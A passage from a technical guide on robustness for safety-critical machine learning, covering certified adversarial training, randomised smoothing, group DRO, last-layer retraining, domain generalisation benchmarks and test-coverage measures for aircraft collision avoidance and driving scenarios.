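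During training, Gowal and colleagues gave the correct class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest, then calculated a worst-case loss from those scores. They combined this with the ordinary loss and raised ε slowly from zero, because training was unstable otherwise. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The bounds are loose for an ordinary network, but they became much tighter as training changed the weights. With ε at 8/255, the team could prove that 32 percent of CIFAR-10 test images were safe from any permitted change, compared with 22 percent for the best earlier method.

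More accurate bounds have usually produced worse networks, apparently because they make the loss harder to minimise. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain how current methods get around this. An attack gives a loss that is never higher than the true worst case, and interval bounds give one that is never lower:

loss under attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from interval bounds

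The leading methods train on a mixture of the two. This training does not guarantee robustness, so a separate program has to check the finished network, using proof methods described in a later section. Melis and colleagues first train a "teacher" network adversarially. They then train the final network to give the same answers on attacked images as the teacher gives on the clean versions, while the interval loss keeps the final network easy to verify. Their method certified up to 5.4 percentage points more images than a related method that copies the teacher's internal features.

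Recent advances in certified training were smaller than claimed, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). Researchers usually report each method at a single setting, although every method can trade clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) for certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos searched for the best combinations each method could reach, and found that many published settings were poorly tuned and no method was best throughout. SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high, while MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. A safety team should therefore decide how much clean accuracy it needs before it compares methods. It should also expect certified networks to do far worse, in general, on clean data than ordinary ones.

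### Randomised smoothing

Interval bounds become too loose for very large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the input without changing that answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other. The answer stays the same for every change shorter than

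R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all networks that give the top answer with probability p_A before the move, the most fragile has a flat boundary between the classes, at right angles to δ. After the move, even that network gives the top answer with probability

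Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The argument assumes nothing about how the network works, so it applies to networks of any size.

A tester has to estimate p_A by sampling. To be 99.9 percent confident that p_A is at least 0.99, the tester needs 688 noisy copies of the input, even if the network gives the same answer to all of them. Certifying each of 30 camera frames a second this way would require a car to run its network more than 20,000 times a second.

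More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 67 percent ordinary accuracy with σ = 0.25, and could certify correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of images. With σ = 1, ordinary accuracy fell to 44 percent, and they could certify correct answers within a radius of 3 for 12 percent of images.

These radii are not comparable with a limit on each pixel. A radius of 1 allows a change of 255 levels in one pixel, or about eight levels in each of 1,000 pixels. A change of eight levels in every colour value of a 224 × 224 image has a length of about 12.2, more than ten times the radius of 1.16 in the example. Anyone who relies on a certificate in a safety case has to state which measure of distance it uses.

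### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on adversarial training often omit how accurate the same network would have been without it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. Across four tests, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 points lower than that of models with a matched architecture trained without adversarial training.

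| Test and permitted change | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

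These losses are approximate. For 94 of the 184 models with a match, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used the accuracy of a related one. About a quarter of the robust models in the largest CIFAR-10 group also had extra training data, which may make the loss look smaller than it is. The newest model dates from 2024, so the comparison leaves out two years of work.

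The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit has 93.6 percent clean accuracy and 75.3 percent robust accuracy, so it misclassifies almost one in four images under attack. By comparison, the hypothetical car in an earlier section must miss no more than one pedestrian in 20,000, even with a good independent monitor.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary network is right on 96 percent of clean images and on none of the attacked ones. The robust model makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 3 percent of its inputs. That calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If a successful attack could cause a crash and most ordinary errors could not, the robust model would be the better choice even if attacks were much rarer.

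### Whether the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the trade-off is inherent. In an invented example, one strong feature, with a value of +1 or −1, predicts the class correctly 95 percent of the time. Another 10,000 weak features each have a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct class and a standard deviation of 1. Their average predicts the class correctly 99.9 percent of the time, so a model trained in the ordinary way will use them. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can reverse the average and make that model wrong 99.9 percent of the time. A model that withstands the attack has to ignore the weak features, which limits its accuracy to 95 percent.

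The example proves that some data force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but it does not prove this for photographs. People still recognise a photograph after every pixel has changed by up to eight levels, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust is possible in principle. On this view, the loss of accuracy comes from limited data, the network's design or the way developers train it. Pang and colleagues, whom Bunzel cites for the opposing side, argued in 2022 that a better definition of robustness could reconcile the two goals.

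Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found evidence that part of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. When they weakened the training attacks only for images that the network classified correctly by a narrow margin, clean accuracy improved and robustness barely changed. Their full method reached 82.8 percent clean and 51.7 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network, a small improvement over the 82.3 and 50.8 percent of a leading 2025 method. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a larger gain from an addition to standard adversarial training, which raised a small network's accuracy against a combination of attacks by 5 points, with a modest drop in clean accuracy.

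Robust training also changes which images a network gets wrong. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same ImageNet network on unaltered images. The robust version was right on 4.3 percent of images that the ordinary one got wrong, and wrong on 10 percent that the ordinary one got right. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to fine image detail that misleads ordinary networks. Some of the disagreement may be chance, since two copies of one network trained with different random seeds also disagree on many images. Accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily as the changes permitted in training grew, from 76.2 percent for the ordinary network to 73.2, 70.4 and 62.8 percent for networks trained against changes of length up to 0.5, 1 and 3.

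The theoretical dispute remains open, but developers face a loss of clean accuracy either way. The average loss has shrunk. In Bunzel's data, the mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6 percent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 percent for those published in 2024. A team should train an ordinary and a robust version of its own model and compare their errors in each operating condition, because a small average loss could come mostly from rare cases.

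### Language models

Adversarial training has only partly carried over to language models. Text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter, so an attacker has to replace, add or reorder words. The permitted changes are also hard to define, because inserting a single word such as "not" can reverse the correct answer, while rewording the whole input may leave it the same.

Developers therefore usually train language models on attacks that people or other models have found, such as prompts that disguise a forbidden request. Some also make small changes to the numbers inside the network, where gradients are available. This training makes known attacks less likely to succeed, but a new kind of prompt may still work, and the model may start to refuse harmless requests. No method guarantees that a general-purpose language model will resist every harmful prompt.

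Guarantees do exist for narrower tasks. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) calculates bounds for models that classify documents when an attacker may replace words with synonyms, and none of the sampled replacements broke a bound. A hospital could use such bounds for a program that sorts clinical notes, provided the list of synonyms is medically sound. The bounds would not cover a misleading sentence pasted into a note. Models that also accept images and use software tools can be attacked in more ways, and *Auto-ART* cites work that found systematic weaknesses in them.

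### When small changes are the right threat

This training suits a system when the permitted changes match ones that can happen to its inputs. For example, an attacker might alter a digital file, such as a scan sent to an automated diagnosis service, or a measurement might contain an error with a known limit.

The collision-avoidance network is a good candidate for this training. It has few inputs, such as the distance and relative altitude of the other aircraft, and engineers know roughly how inaccurate each sensor is, so they can give each input its own range. The network is also small enough for interval bounds to be useful. Engineers still need to exclude from this training the regions where the correct advice changes. If the table lists "climb" just above some altitude difference and "descend" just below it, training the network to give the same advice on both sides would introduce an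 error.

Choosing the allowed changes takes more care for the hospital model, because a single ε for every entry in the record would make no clinical sense. A range of a few percent may describe the error in a blood test, but not a missing result or an observation that staff entered two hours late.

A limit on how much each pixel can change excludes most ordinary dangers for the car's cameras. If the light dims by 10 percent, a pixel at level 200 falls to 180, far outside a limit of eight levels, although the scene is just as easy to recognise. Moving an image sideways by one pixel can cause an even larger change along the edge of a dark object. A sticker on a road sign greatly changes a few pixels and doesn't affect the rest. Athalye and colleagues note that training against one measure of distance gives only limited protection under others, so a high AutoAttack score is weak evidence of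 robustness to stickers. It is weaker still for rain, a new city or a different group of patients, which call for other training methods.

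## Training for changed conditions and rare groups

Suppose a model is right on 98 percent of common cases, which make up 95 percent of the data, and on 60 percent of rare ones. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 96 percent. A model that got 95 percent right in both groups would do better wherever rare cases were much more common, but ordinary training favours the first model because its average is a point higher.

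*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a starker example, using "domain" for a source of data such as a hospital or a city. One model is wrong on 30 percent of cases in every domain. Another makes no errors in half the domains but is wrong on 50 percent of cases in the others. Ordinary training picks the second model because its average error is lower, at 25 percent.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) separates two versions of the problem. In subpopulation shift, the training data contain every group the model will be used on, but in different proportions. In domain generalisation, the model has to work in a domain that is missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Developers can give more weight to a rare group in their training data, but they have no data from the new hospital to weight.

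### Varying the training data

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples and keeps their labels. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes it as removing features. If a network is trained on images of the same object under many colour casts, colour stops predicting the label and the network relies on it less.

Developers have to know which changes will occur in use and which of those leave the correct answer unchanged. Randomly changing the colours in training images could help a pedestrian detector but would ruin a model that reads traffic lights. A hospital team could randomly delete some blood test results from its training data to prepare its model for a ward that orders fewer tests. These methods give little protection against changes the developers did not anticipate. Koh and colleagues cite work in which training on blurred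 images improved accuracy on real blurry photographs, but also work in which models that resisted artificial image damage still lost accuracy on new data sets.

Developers who train in simulation can randomly vary the lighting, surface textures, camera position and physics. This method, called domain randomisation, is meant to produce a model that handles the real world as one more variation. The ranges have to include the real values, which developers may not know, and very wide ranges make the task harder to learn. Like other synthetic data, randomised scenes vary only in the ways the simulator allows.

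### Giving rare groups more weight

The simplest way to protect a known group is to divide the loss on each example by its group's share of the data. With shares of 95 and 5 percent, each rare case counts 19 times as much as a common one, so the two groups have equal total weight.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sets the weights by how badly the model is doing on each group. If L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g, the goal is

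min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

The training program gives each group a weight q_g, with all the weights adding up to 1. It repeatedly updates them by

q_g ← q_g exp(ηL_g) / Σ q_h exp(ηL_h), summed over all groups h

where η sets the size of the step, and then changes the model to reduce Σ q_g L_g. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.1 and 0.9. With η = 1, the update multiplies the weights by 1.11 and 2.46, and dividing by their sum gives 0.31 and 0.69. If the losses stay the same, the next update raises the second weight to 0.83. Real training uses smaller steps, so that the weights don't swing back and forth.

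*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compared the approaches on three data sets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model performs worst.

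| Data set | Smallest group in training | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, fixed weights | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

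Group DRO did this well only with strong regularisation, which means stopping a network from fitting its training data perfectly. With standard settings, the CelebA networks reached almost 100 percent training accuracy in every group, and worst-group test accuracy was 41.1 percent with either ordinary training or group DRO. Once every group's training loss is near zero, giving the worst group more weight has almost no effect. With a thousandfold larger penalty on large network weights, worst-group test accuracy on CelebA was 86.7 percent with group DRO and 37.8 percent with ordinary training.

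Small groups are also easier to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. On the Waterbirds dataset, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent.

Both ways of weighting require someone to name the groups in advance, so they don't help groups that nobody listed. Group DRO can also put most of its weight on a group whose labels are wrong, because the loss there stays high whatever the model learns. Extra weight doesn't always reduce the gaps between groups. In records of New York police stops, Koh and colleagues found that a model's accuracy differed widely between racial groups and locations, and that training models specifically on the worst-served groups did not reduce these differences. The data for those groups seemed to be noisier.

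### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network's last layer combines the features extracted by earlier layers into a score for each answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that networks that rely on a shortcut have often learned the right features too. They trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on ordinary test images but 94 percent when the same birds were shown on a plain grey background.

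Deep feature reweighting trains the whole network normally, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent on Waterbirds and from 46.9 to 88.3 percent on CelebA, about the same as group DRO. The method took minutes on one GPU and needed group labels only for the tuning data.

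Retraining only the last layer can't recover a feature the network never learned. In one test, Kirichenko and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph of a car or truck, so that the digit perfectly predicted the vehicle. A retrained last layer could not reliably identify the vehicle from the features that network had learned. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it could help the worst group, but the models remained susceptible to shortcuts.

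Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority cases from 0.05 to 1, separately for the two stages of training, while keeping the amount of data constant. Their results largely overturned earlier reports of gains even when the retraining data were as unbalanced as the original data. Such gains would have made group labels unnecessary. Two popular methods that seemed to work without group labels had been balancing the groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to cases that the first model got wrong. A hospital using last-layer retraining therefore has to find records in which the shortcut fails, and those may be scarce.

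### Learning what stays the same across sites

Developers with data from several sites can look for features whose relationship to the answer is the same at all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the best-known version, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), in 2019. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) defines it as seeking a representation for which one classifier is the best choice in every training domain at once. If Φ turns an input into features, w turns the features into an answer, and L_e is the loss in domain e, the goal is

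min over Φ and w of Σ L_e(w∘Φ), where w must also minimise L_e(w∘Φ) in each domain separately

In practice, training adds a penalty that grows when different domains would need different last layers.

In a hypothetical example, a certain shadow on an X-ray indicates pneumonia 80 percent of the time at each of two hospitals. A mark left by the portable scanner coincides with pneumonia 90 percent of the time at the first hospital and 60 percent at the second. A classifier that used the mark would need to weight it differently at each hospital, so the penalty in invariant risk minimization (IRM) pushes the network to rely on the shadow instead. But if the mark coincided with pneumonia 90 percent of the time at both hospitals, the penalty would not discourage its use, and the model could fail at a third hospital that scans everyone with portable machines. IRM can also discard a useful feature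 if the two hospitals label pneumonia by different standards.

A related method, CORAL, makes the averages and covariances of the network's features match across domains. This assumes that the features should be similar in every domain. If one hospital has sicker patients than another, forcing a match can remove information the model needs.

### What the large comparisons found

By 2020 there were dozens of such methods, and most papers reported an improvement over ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, to compare them fairly. They ran ordinary training and eight specialised methods on seven image collections, hiding one domain at a time. They tried 20 random settings per method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. When they chose settings using data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent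 on the hidden domains, and the specialised methods averaged between 65.5 and 67.2 percent. Ordinary training also beat the earlier published results, probably because they used a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning.

Some of DomainBed's tasks are artificial, such as recognising cartoons after training on photographs. WILDS contains ten data sets with shifts that occur in real use. Four of them show the range of results. The figures are percentages correct, except for the wildlife cameras, which use macro-F1 scores out of 100.

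| Task and new conditions | Ordinary training, comparison without the shift | Ordinary training, new conditions | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Satellite images, later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
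| Toxic online comments, worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The specialised methods clearly helped only with the online comments, the one data set of the ten with a purely subpopulation shift. Even there, CORAL and IRM gained because the team's versions sampled the minority groups more often. The tumour results varied by five to eight points between repeats, which is too much to rank the methods reliably.

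Koh and colleagues chose data sets in which accuracy fell when conditions changed, so WILDS provides little evidence of how often a new site causes a problem. They left out a driving data set because object recognition was not appreciably worse in new locations.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) later made a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on six data sets and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ordinary training. Their results are somewhat better than that for one method, MOOSA, which also trains the network to predict one kind of input from another and to reassemble shuffled pieces. Its average accuracy was about 1 to 8 points higher than that of ordinary training in all ten of the main comparisons that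 trained on several domains.

The largest gain came in diagnosing electric motor faults from vibration and sound under new operating conditions, where MOOSA reached 78.2 percent accuracy and ordinary training reached 69.9. But the method that did best on two of the four kitchen-video comparisons came last on the motors. A network trained on data from the new operating conditions reached 99.9 percent, so at least for the motors, having that data helped far more than any choice of algorithm. Every method also lost a lot of accuracy when an input was damaged or missing, which matters for a car that may lose a sensor.

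### Choosing a version on the wrong data

Every method has settings, such as the strength of IRM's penalty, and choosing them poorly can cancel the method's benefit. In Colored MNIST, one of the datasets in DomainBed, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label, but the strength and direction of that relationship differ between domains. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the hidden domain, IRM averaged 70.2 percent accuracy and ordinary training 58.5 percent. When they used data from the training domains instead, IRM averaged 51.8 percent and ordinary training 52.0 percent.

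The tuning data contain the same shortcut as the training data, so choosing the version of a model with the highest tuning score can select one that fails in a new domain. Suppose one version relies on colour and scores 85 percent on the tuning set, while another relies on shape and scores 73 percent. A team going by tuning score would choose the first, but in a new domain where the colours are swapped, it scores 15 percent and the second still scores 73.

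Developers usually have no data yet from the new setting to tune on. They can instead hold out one training site at a time and choose the hyperparameters that do best on the held-out site. In DomainBed, ordinary training averaged 63.8 percent when tuned this way and 67.0 percent when tuned on the training domains. Most of that gap comes from Colored MNIST, and without it the averages are 68.7 and 69.5 percent. Koh and colleagues found that tuning on separate domains worked as well or better in WILDS. They suggest this may be because WILDS has many more domains, which are also more alike. A held-out hospital may be a poor guide to a new one if developers have data from only three very different hospitals, but it is probably a good guide if they have data from 30.

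Methods for rare groups have the same weakness. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all of them use group labels to choose settings, even those that train without such labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports that its method, which never uses group labels, beat two methods that need them for tuning. Other teams would have to confirm this result before a safety team relied on it.

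### Broad pretraining

Developers can take a model that someone else has trained on a huge, varied dataset and train it further on their own data, instead of starting from random weights. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet, kept far more of its accuracy on sketches, paintings and other unusual images than earlier classifiers did.

Much of that advantage seems to come from training on such images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) traced CLIP's success on sketches and paintings to similar images in its training data, rather than to an ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of image. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) confirmed that a more diverse mix of training domains helps, but adding a domain did not always help with objects the model had never seen in that domain. For example, a model trained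 on many night scenes and many daytime images of wheelchairs may still miss a wheelchair at night.

Further training can also reduce the benefit of pretraining. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) trained CLIP further on ImageNet and found that its performance got worse on data sets that differed more from ImageNet. Pretraining is therefore most useful where public data resemble the new setting, as they do for street scenes. Public data are much less likely to cover one hospital's patient records.

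Pretraining also makes the DomainBed results harder to interpret, since most of its networks started from ImageNet weights. A pretrained network may have already seen images like those in the "hidden" domain, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises the test's rules for not addressing this.

### Side effects of adversarial training

Training a model against tiny worst-case changes to its inputs may also make it more dependent on shortcuts. Moayeri and colleagues described this trade-off in 2022. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when it occurs in a simple model with two features, a core feature that always points to the right label and a shortcut that points to it with probability ζ. Each feature has a separability m = μ²/σ², where the class centres lie at ±μ and σ is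 the spread. A feature with a larger m is easier to read.

They trained a linear classifier, shifted every training example slightly against it, and trained a second classifier on the shifted data. They then compared the two on test data in which the shortcut was right only half the time. When the shortcut was easier to read than the core feature and ζ was high, the shifts made the second classifier less accurate, whether they limited the change to each feature or the total length of the change. With a limit on each feature, the shifts could instead improve accuracy if the shortcut was only moderately reliable or if the core feature was easier to read.

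Experiments on artificial data matched the theory, including those with standard adversarial training, but the paper includes no tests on neural networks or real data. If the result carries over, hospital X-rays look like the bad case, because the network in the X-ray study could identify the hospital almost perfectly. Separability is hard to measure in real images, so a team should compare worst-group accuracy with and without adversarial training.

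### Which method to try

Before choosing a method, the team should train a model with plenty of data from the group or site where the current model does poorly, and check whether the new model does better there. If it doesn't, as with the police records, the problem is probably in the measurements or labels, and none of these methods will help much.

If the team has group labels for all the training data, it can start with fixed group weights and then try group DRO with strong regularisation. If it has labels for only a few hundred or a few thousand cases, last-layer retraining takes less compute and works about as well. Either way, the team should choose between versions by worst-group accuracy and check how many cases that figure is based on. If the smallest group has 50 tuning cases, one error changes that group's accuracy by two percentage points.

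A team with data from several sites should first pool the data and train in the ordinary way, with augmentation that imitates the observed differences between sites. It can then try CORAL, IRM or a newer method, and keep that method only if it does better than ordinary training on sites held out of training. The final test needs at least one more site that has been kept out of both training and tuning. If the team already knows where the model will be deployed next, it should collect labelled data there before trying more algorithms.

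When a team has no information about the shift, the most reasonable start is a broadly pretrained model, augmentation with physically plausible changes, and careful ordinary training. Some methods infer the groups, often from cases that a first model gets wrong, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares several of them. Such methods can misidentify mislabeled examples as a rare group. Without data from other conditions, the team also cannot tell which version of the model will perform best in them. It should limit the operational design domain to conditions it has tested, and widen it as data from new ones arrive.

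## Measuring test coverage

A team that limits a model to the conditions it has tested needs a record of those conditions. Coverage summarizes that record as the fraction of the team's defined conditions, combinations or internal states that its tests have exercised. Unlike representativeness, coverage doesn't depend on how often a condition appears, so one rainy night among a million recordings is enough to cover rainy nights.

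Test coverage is the fraction of a total that the tests cover, and it depends heavily on what people choose as the total. A safety case also needs some reason to believe that models tested with higher coverage fail less often in use. For most measures, nobody has shown this, and for some the evidence is against it.

### Counting every combination

EASA expects test data to cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), but its 2024 concept paper leaves open how to measure that. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) proposed a method in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* and tried it on VerticalCAS, an open-source collision-avoidance system inspired by an early version of ACAS X. They divided each variable into bins and counted the combinations.

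| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins after collapsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the other aircraft (the intruder) relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | Nine kinds | 9 | 1 |
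| All combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

The team then removed combinations that could not lead to a conflict, which they defined as a vertical gap of less than 100 feet at the closest approach. In their simulated encounters the intruder flies level, so only the pilot's own aircraft can close the gap. It does so at 3,200 feet per minute at most, or 53.3 feet per second. With τ seconds left, a conflict is possible only if the present gap is no larger than

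h_max(τ) = 100 + 53.3τ feet

At 10 seconds the limit is 633 feet. Two aircraft 700 feet apart at that moment will still be at least 167 feet apart when they pass. At about 26 seconds the limit reaches 1,500 feet, the edge of the ODD, and excludes nothing from then on. The team also dropped encounters in which the pilot's aircraft is moving away from the intruder's altitude, either below it and descending or above it and climbing. The two rules left 76,416 combinations.

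The team had 1.97 million records from earlier simulations. These fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36 percent, with an average of about 300 records per occupied combination. After the team applied the physical limits, the records covered 2,001 of 76,416 combinations, or 2.62 percent. The team therefore considered more than two-thirds of the occupied combinations irrelevant to safety.

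Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so a low figure is unsurprising. The method also lists the missing combinations, which is more useful than the percentage because engineers can turn them into new test encounters.

### Testing the reduction

Stefani and colleagues write that their limits discard no combination relevant to safety, but this holds only while the intruder flies level. If the intruder can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the vertical gap can close twice as fast, and their formula gives a limit of 1,167 feet at 10 seconds instead of 633. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes the original VerticalCAS, which allows both aircraft to climb or descend at up to 6,000 feet per minute. At those rates, the limit at 10 seconds would be 2,100 feet, which is outside the altitude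 range of the coverage study.

The rule about aircraft moving apart also fails. Suppose the pilot is descending at 500 feet per minute, and an intruder 400 feet above is descending at 3,000. The rule drops this encounter because the pilot is below the intruder and descending, but the gap is shrinking by 2,500 feet per minute and will close in under 10 seconds.

Some of the dropped encounters are worth testing even when the intruder is flying level. The rule assumes that the aircraft will keep moving apart, but that depends partly on the advice under test. A network that wrongly advises a descending pilot to climb towards an aircraft overhead can create a conflict.

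The team put all values of the previous advice into one bin because this variable keeps instructions consistent from one second to the next and doesn't describe the geometry of the encounter. But VerticalCAS has a separate network for each of the nine kinds of previous advice, so a combination counts as covered once any one of the nine has run on it. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports a failure that depends on the previous advice. After advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, a network gave unsafe advice to reverse and descend. Testing the same geometry after "clear of conflict" would have exercised a different network.

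If the team restored both variables, its records would cover at most 0.1 percent of the 55,296,000 combinations, because the records contain only level intruders. Julian and Kochenderfer's safety proof also assumes a level intruder, and they left climbing and descending intruders to future work. Because the proof, the simulations and the coverage total all share this assumption, their agreement provides little evidence about encounters in which the intruder climbs or descends.

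Stefani and colleagues offer the study as a small demonstration and explain how to extend the altitude limit to a manoeuvring intruder. The method looks sound, but its result depends on what the engineers decide to leave out, so each removal needs a stated reason and a reviewer who tries to find an exception.

### Covering pairs of conditions

Counting every combination becomes impractical as parameters are added. Suppose the ODD of a driverless car has ten parameters, such as light, rain and road type, with four values each. That makes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

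Combinatorial testing usually aims to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. Ten parameters with four values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each of these has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 720. Each test fixes all ten parameters and so covers 45 pairs of values, which means that covering all 720 takes at least 720/45 = 16 tests. In practice, a program that chooses the tests needs a few dozen. Engineers must first remove impossible pairs, such as snow at 35 °C, from the total.

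Covering pairs works well for faults that need only one or two conditions, but it can miss a fault that needs three, such as a pedestrian detector failing only when dark clothing, night and heavy rain occur together. The tests might include dark clothing at night, dark clothing in heavy rain, and heavy rain at night, without including all three together. The ten parameters have 120 × 64 = 7,680 triples of values, and one test covers 120 of them, so 30 tests cover at most 47 percent.

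Collision avoidance is an awkward case for pairs. The aircraft are on course for a conflict when

h + (intruder's vertical rate − own vertical rate) × τ

lies between −100 and 100 feet, where h is the intruder's relative altitude and the rates are in feet per second. That condition involves four variables at once. Tests could include every pair of bins and still leave out most of the dangerous combinations. EASA's guidance nevertheless anticipates coverage of pairs, as Stefani and colleagues note in their study of representativeness. An applicant could treat pairs as a minimum and test all combinations of variables that physics links together.

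The same study describes CACTus, a framework by Diemert and colleagues that uses combinatorial testing and expert judgement to derive a manageable set of scenarios from an ODD. A hospital cannot create patients to fill in missing combinations. It can only check which pairs of characteristics appear in its records, such as patients over 80 who came from intensive care, and then collect more data or not use the model for the uncovered group.

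### Scenario coverage for driving

Engineers define types of driving scenario, such as a slower car cutting in ahead or a child running out between parked vehicles. They do this because a driving test is a sequence of events, and a list of fixed conditions describes it poorly. Each type has its own parameters, so a team can report the share of types it has tested and, within each type, the share of parameter combinations.

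People compile the list of scenario types from crash records, traffic rules, recorded drives and their own judgement. Suppose a company has tested 190 of 200 types, or 95 percent. If reviewers then find 50 missing types, coverage falls to 76 percent, although neither the car nor the tests have changed.

Bin size matters as much as the list. In the cut-in scenario, one bin might hold gaps of 10 to 20 metres and speed differences of 30 to 40 km/h. To avoid hitting a slower car that holds its speed, the driverless car has to brake at

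a = Δv² / (2(g − Δv·t))

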